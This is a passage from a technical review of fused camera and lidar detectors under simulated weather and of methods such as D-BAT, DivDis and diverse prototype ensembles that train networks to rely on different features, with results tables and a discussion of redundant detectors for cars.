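The detectors lost little of their score in darkness but lost a fifth to more than a third of it when the lidar had fewer beams. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also found that damaging the lidar data reduced accuracy much more than damaging the camera images. In these networks, the camera mainly supplements the lidar, so a lidar fault is hard to make up for.

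The table does not show that fog makes the sensors fail together. Fog did not consistently reduce performance more than the loss of laser beams alone, and the severity levels are not comparable. The strongest fog cuts visibility to 50 metres, while the worst beam loss leaves 4 of 32 beams. The benchmark also does not test fog on one sensor at a time, which would show how much each contributes, and it does not include rain or radar.

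Each detector combines camera and lidar data into one list of objects, so a lower score could mean that neither sensor picked up a pedestrian, or that the lidar did but the network failed to use its data. Neither *MultiCorrupt* nor the 2026 study measured how often separate camera and lidar channels missed the same objects.

The differences between the fused detectors offer some support for processing each sensor's data separately. DeepInteraction, which mixes camera and lidar information early and gives both equal importance, kept only 58% of its score in fog, while the other four kept 75% to 81%. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the robustness of another detector, SparseFusion, partly to its nearly independent branches for each sensor. TransFusion uses only the lidar points to propose object locations. It kept 99% of its score in darkness but only 63% with fewer laser beams, so a clear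 camera image could not fully compensate for the lost lidar data.

Measuring the overlap itself would take little new equipment, because *MultiCorrupt* alters the same nuScenes recordings that Cao and colleagues used. A researcher could run their camera and lidar detectors on the foggy and snowy versions and count the objects that both detectors miss. However, artificial weather may leave out some effects of real weather, such as snow building up on a sensor.

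## Can networks be trained to disagree usefully on unfamiliar inputs?

If nearly every cow in the training images stands in a field, a network can learn to recognise cows by the grass. The loss on those images is then close to zero, so further training changes the network little, and it may never learn what a cow looks like. Researchers call this tendency to learn the easiest feature that fits the data "simplicity bias".

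Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a classifier that has seen only cows on grass and camels on sand. Recognising the animal and recognising the background work equally well on these images, but not on others:

| Image | Network that uses the animal | Network that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel |
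| Camel on grass | camel | cow |

If cows in the training images usually stand on grass, and grass is much easier to learn to recognise than cows, two separately trained networks will probably both rely on the grass. They will pass every test on familiar images but fail to recognise a cow in a desert. Pedestrian detectors could have the same problem if most people in the training images are on pavements or crossings. Two detectors that rely on those surroundings might both miss someone walking along a motorway.

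*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues that shows how strong this bias can be. Each image combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. The networks relied entirely on the digit, so replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks and ensembles also ignored the photographs.

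### Agreeing on labelled images and disagreeing on others

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, use a second set of images, without labels, to push a new network away from the feature that an earlier one learned. Their method is called D-BAT, short for diversity-by-disagreement training. With two possible answers, it works as follows:

1. Train network A normally on the labelled images.
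2. Start network B from random weights, and give it one labelled and one unlabelled image at each step.
3. Calculate B's usual loss on the labelled image.
4. Calculate a penalty for agreeing with A on the unlabelled image.
5. Multiply the penalty by a weight, alpha, add it to the loss and adjust B. Network A does not change.

If A gives "cow" a probability of a and B gives it a probability of b, then

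penalty = −ln[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each picked its answer at random according to its probabilities. If A gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when B also gives it 0.9, and 0.20 when B gives it 0.1.

If B used the background, it would agree with A on every unlabelled image and incur a large penalty. If it gave wrong answers, its loss on the labelled images would rise. B avoids both the penalty and the higher loss by using the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which two features each predict the label perfectly, A uses one, and the unlabelled images contain only mismatched combinations, such as cows on sand.

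In a larger group, each new network is penalised for agreeing with the earlier ones. The developer can then average the networks' probabilities or, with some labelled images from the new conditions, choose the best network. Pagliardini and colleagues train the networks in sequence because training them together was unstable and could miss the simplest solution, which is sometimes the right one.

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. Its loss has three parts:

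loss = error on labelled images + lambda₁ × mutual information between heads + lambda₂ × imbalance

Mutual information measures how much one head's predictions reveal about another's on the unlabelled images, and is zero if the two sets of predictions are independent. Lee and colleagues prefer it to plain disagreement because a head that always predicts the opposite of another disagrees with it on every image while using the same feature. The imbalance term keeps a head from predicting "cow" for every unlabelled image.

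The developer then has to choose a head. DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree, a person labels the top few (16 in most of the experiments), and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. For the cows and camels, one labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would be enough. A person can also choose without new labels, by looking at which parts of a training image each head responds to.

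Lee and colleagues derive a formula for how many randomly chosen images must be labeled to pick the better of two heads. For 95% confidence, it requires about 35 labels if the heads' accuracies differ by 50 percentage points and about 880 if they differ by 10.

DivDis and D-BAT suit different unlabelled data. If all four combinations in the table are equally common, the background doesn't predict the animal, so the mutual information between the two networks' answers is zero, as DivDis requires. If only the mismatched combinations appear, the networks always give opposite answers and the mutual information is at its maximum. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this second case with two simple features. Minimising mutual information selected a classifier that mixed both features, while maximising disagreement selected one that used only the feature the first classifier had ignored. But with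 an even mixture, D-BAT also trains B to disagree with A on the familiar half of the images, where A is right, so alpha has to be small. The best values of alpha in their experiments ranged from a millionth to 1.

### How well the methods work

This table gives the accuracy of the better of two networks, which Pagliardini and colleagues chose using labelled validation images:

| Test | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test conditions | D-BAT, unlabelled images from elsewhere |
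|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, with a digit as the shortcut | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Cars and trucks, with a digit as the shortcut | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds (land and water birds) | 86.0% | 88.7% | – |
| Office-Home (65 kinds of object) | 50.4–51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

In the first two tests, the digit predicted the label perfectly in training and was random afterwards. Ordinary networks did little better than guessing, while D-BAT at least partly found the useful feature. On more natural images, the results range from no clear gain to a gain of 13 percentage points.

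The better D-BAT network was wrong on 6.9% of the Camelyon17 images, so the pair had coincident errors on at most that share. Pagliardini and colleagues did not report how often both ordinary networks were wrong, so the reduction in coincident errors is unknown.

Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds harder by training only on water birds over water and land birds over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two separately trained networks reached 34.8% together. Using labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to use the background. DivDis reached 82.4%.

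DivDis also reached 90.4% accuracy on Camelyon17, compared with 67.7% to 86.7% for five other methods that use unlabelled images. It did less well on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. Another method reached 81.1% on that group when researchers tuned it with group labels, and 40.6% when they tuned it without them.

A test on chest X-rays was closer to a real safety problem. Many images of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a network can learn to look for the drain. The researchers measured the chance that a network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. For patients with no drain, DivDis raised this chance from 0.717 to only 0.737. To get this gain, the researchers selected the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing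 about the shortcut in advance.

The methods also need enough networks or heads to learn the harder features as well as the easy ones. In another test, each image combined four pictures that all predicted the label in training. The four heads of DivDis reached 99.4% accuracy on digits, 75.1% on house numbers and 66.1% on clothing, but only 53.4% on photographs, where guessing gives 50%. If only the photograph still predicted the label in new conditions, the heads would do little better than guessing.

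### When the unlabelled images are the wrong ones

Both methods assume that the developer can get unlabelled images in which the shortcut no longer works. For a car's first snowfall, the developer would need recordings of snow beforehand. A developer with such recordings could also label some of them and train both detectors on those. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two methods that use labelled images in this way, testing them on images of birds and faces. DivDis did better with 4 labels than the alternatives did with 128, so its advantage is greatest when labels are scarce.

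Unlabelled images sometimes help even when they don't come from the test conditions. On Camelyon17, D-BAT kept about two thirds of its gain when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images. For cars and trucks, it kept about a third when the unlabelled images were photographs of frogs, cats and other things. On Office-Home, using artworks as the unlabelled images did not improve the best network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

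Poorly chosen unlabelled images can create a new shortcut. Suppose detector A relies on pavements and the unlabelled images all show heavy snow. Detector B could also rely on pavements, but learn to reverse its answer whenever there is snow. It would then fit the labelled images and disagree with A on the unlabelled ones, as D-BAT requires, without learning anything new about people. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that this happens when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning another feature. They found that larger networks needed a smaller alpha, which they attribute partly to larger networks finding such shortcuts more easily.

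Disagreement is also harmful if A is right. If A detects people well in snow, the penalty pushes B to miss people that A finds and to report people where A correctly reports none. Without labels, the developer cannot tell whether the penalty is correcting a shared mistake or creating new ones.

### Diversity without images from the new conditions

A later method replaces the unlabelled images with labelled ones held out from training. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to extract features, freezes it and puts 15 small classifiers on top. Each classifier learns one typical point, or prototype, per class and assigns an image to the class with the nearest one. The loss penalises similar prototypes, and each classifier trains on a different random subset of the held-out images. The system averages the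 classifiers' answers, so nobody has to choose between them.

Accuracy on the worst group rose from 77.9% to 94.1% on the original Waterbirds and from 66.5% to 84.6% on CelebA, but fell from 69.4% to 68.9% on a set of online comments.

Diversity probably accounts for less than half of this gain. On four datasets, going from one prototype per class to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.7% of its starting value, while the full method's gain over ordinary training works out at about 16%. The held-out images may explain much of the rest. In Waterbirds, half of the held-out birds of each type appear on the unusual background, so even a single new classifier can learn from labelled examples that the background is unreliable. The 15 classifiers also share one feature extractor, so they could not serve as redundant channels.

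In his 2026 dissertation, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis looked for a method that requires no information about the new conditions. His first approach is based on the idea that the most important features correspond to a few main directions in each layer's weights. After training a network, he recorded the top three directions in every layer, then trained a new network that could not use them. He repeated this many times.

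Training networks to disagree worked on the images that join a digit to a car or truck. The early networks did not use the photographs. Networks from later rounds did, since swapping the car for a truck, or the reverse, made them wrong more than 60% of the time. These later networks also made more errors on ordinary test images, because the photographs are harder to classify than the digits.

Yunis then trained groups of ten larger networks on small versions of the ImageNet photographs. To test their features on new data, he froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on all their features together, using labelled images from CIFAR-100:

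| Features from | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten ordinary networks | 29.8% |
| Ten networks kept away from earlier weight directions | 30.4% |
| Ten networks with a penalty for similar representations | 35.7% |

Blocking the weight directions made little difference, probably because a network can learn the same feature with its weights arranged differently. The penalty in the last row avoids this problem by comparing which images each network represents as similar, rather than the networks' weights. It improved accuracy by about six points over ordinary networks.

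However, this result came from one classifier trained on the features of all ten networks, using labelled examples of the new task. It shows that the networks together had extracted more useful information, but not that any one of them would have been right alone or that a vote among them would have improved.

The penalty did not help language models. Yunis trained groups of six on short stories and tested their averaged predictions on Simple English Wikipedia. He also tried negative correlation learning (NCL) and two losses that gave extra weight to words that an earlier model had found difficult:

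| Training method | Loss on unfamiliar text (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 7.68 |
| Penalty for similar representations, five versions | 7.69–7.72 |
| NCL, three versions | 7.66–7.69 |
| Extra weight on an earlier model's errors, two versions | 7.65–7.66 |
| Extra weight where an earlier model was unsure, two versions | 7.65 |

None of these methods was clearly better than an ordinary ensemble, given uncertainties of 0.01 to 0.05. The representation penalty made the models' internal activity different but left their predictions much the same. Yunis also tried weighting the models unequally in the average, based on each model's confidence or its distance from the group, but this did not help. He suspects that these signals cannot separate differing predictions that are right from those that are wrong.

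### Having a right answer and knowing which it is

For redundant channels, it matters whether at least one network is right and whether the system can identify which one. D-BAT and DivDis use labelled images to choose a network once, before the system goes into use. This could help a developer adapt a car to a new region. But the car loses its redundancy if it then runs only the chosen detector, and if it runs both, it still has to settle each disagreement on the road without labels.

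Pagliardini and colleagues report the best evidence for combining the networks at run time. On Camelyon17, averaging two D-BAT networks gave 91.9% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for two ordinary networks. With unlabelled images from another hospital, the D-BAT average was 85.9%. The better D-BAT network alone scored higher in both cases, at 93.1% and 88.8% respectively, so averaging lost some of its correct answers.

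The networks' confidence may not help settle disagreements. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a network that has learned a shortcut can be highly confident and wrong when the shortcut fails. In a test with groups of three networks, *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) found that when training included a perfect shortcut, the networks disagreed fully and with full confidence on virtually all test images. A majority vote can also fail, because two networks that look for grass would outvote one that recognises the cow.

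A car that brakes if either detector reports a person can avoid a miss without identifying which detector is right. This rule is therefore where the diversity from DivDis is most relevant. On Waterbirds, one DivDis head learned to recognise the birds, while separate training produced no network that did. But detectors can disagree too much. If two detectors disagreed on every snowy image, they would never be wrong together, and coverage would be 100%. Exactly one of them would report a person in each of those images, so the car would brake constantly in snow, whether or not anyone was there. If the car braked only when both detectors reported a person, it would never brake in snow.

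Disagreement might be more useful as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, used images from the other five as unlabelled data, and then tested the networks on objects from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on familiar classes fell only from 92% to 91.2%. A car could slow down when its detectors disagree like this, even if it had no way to determine which one was right.
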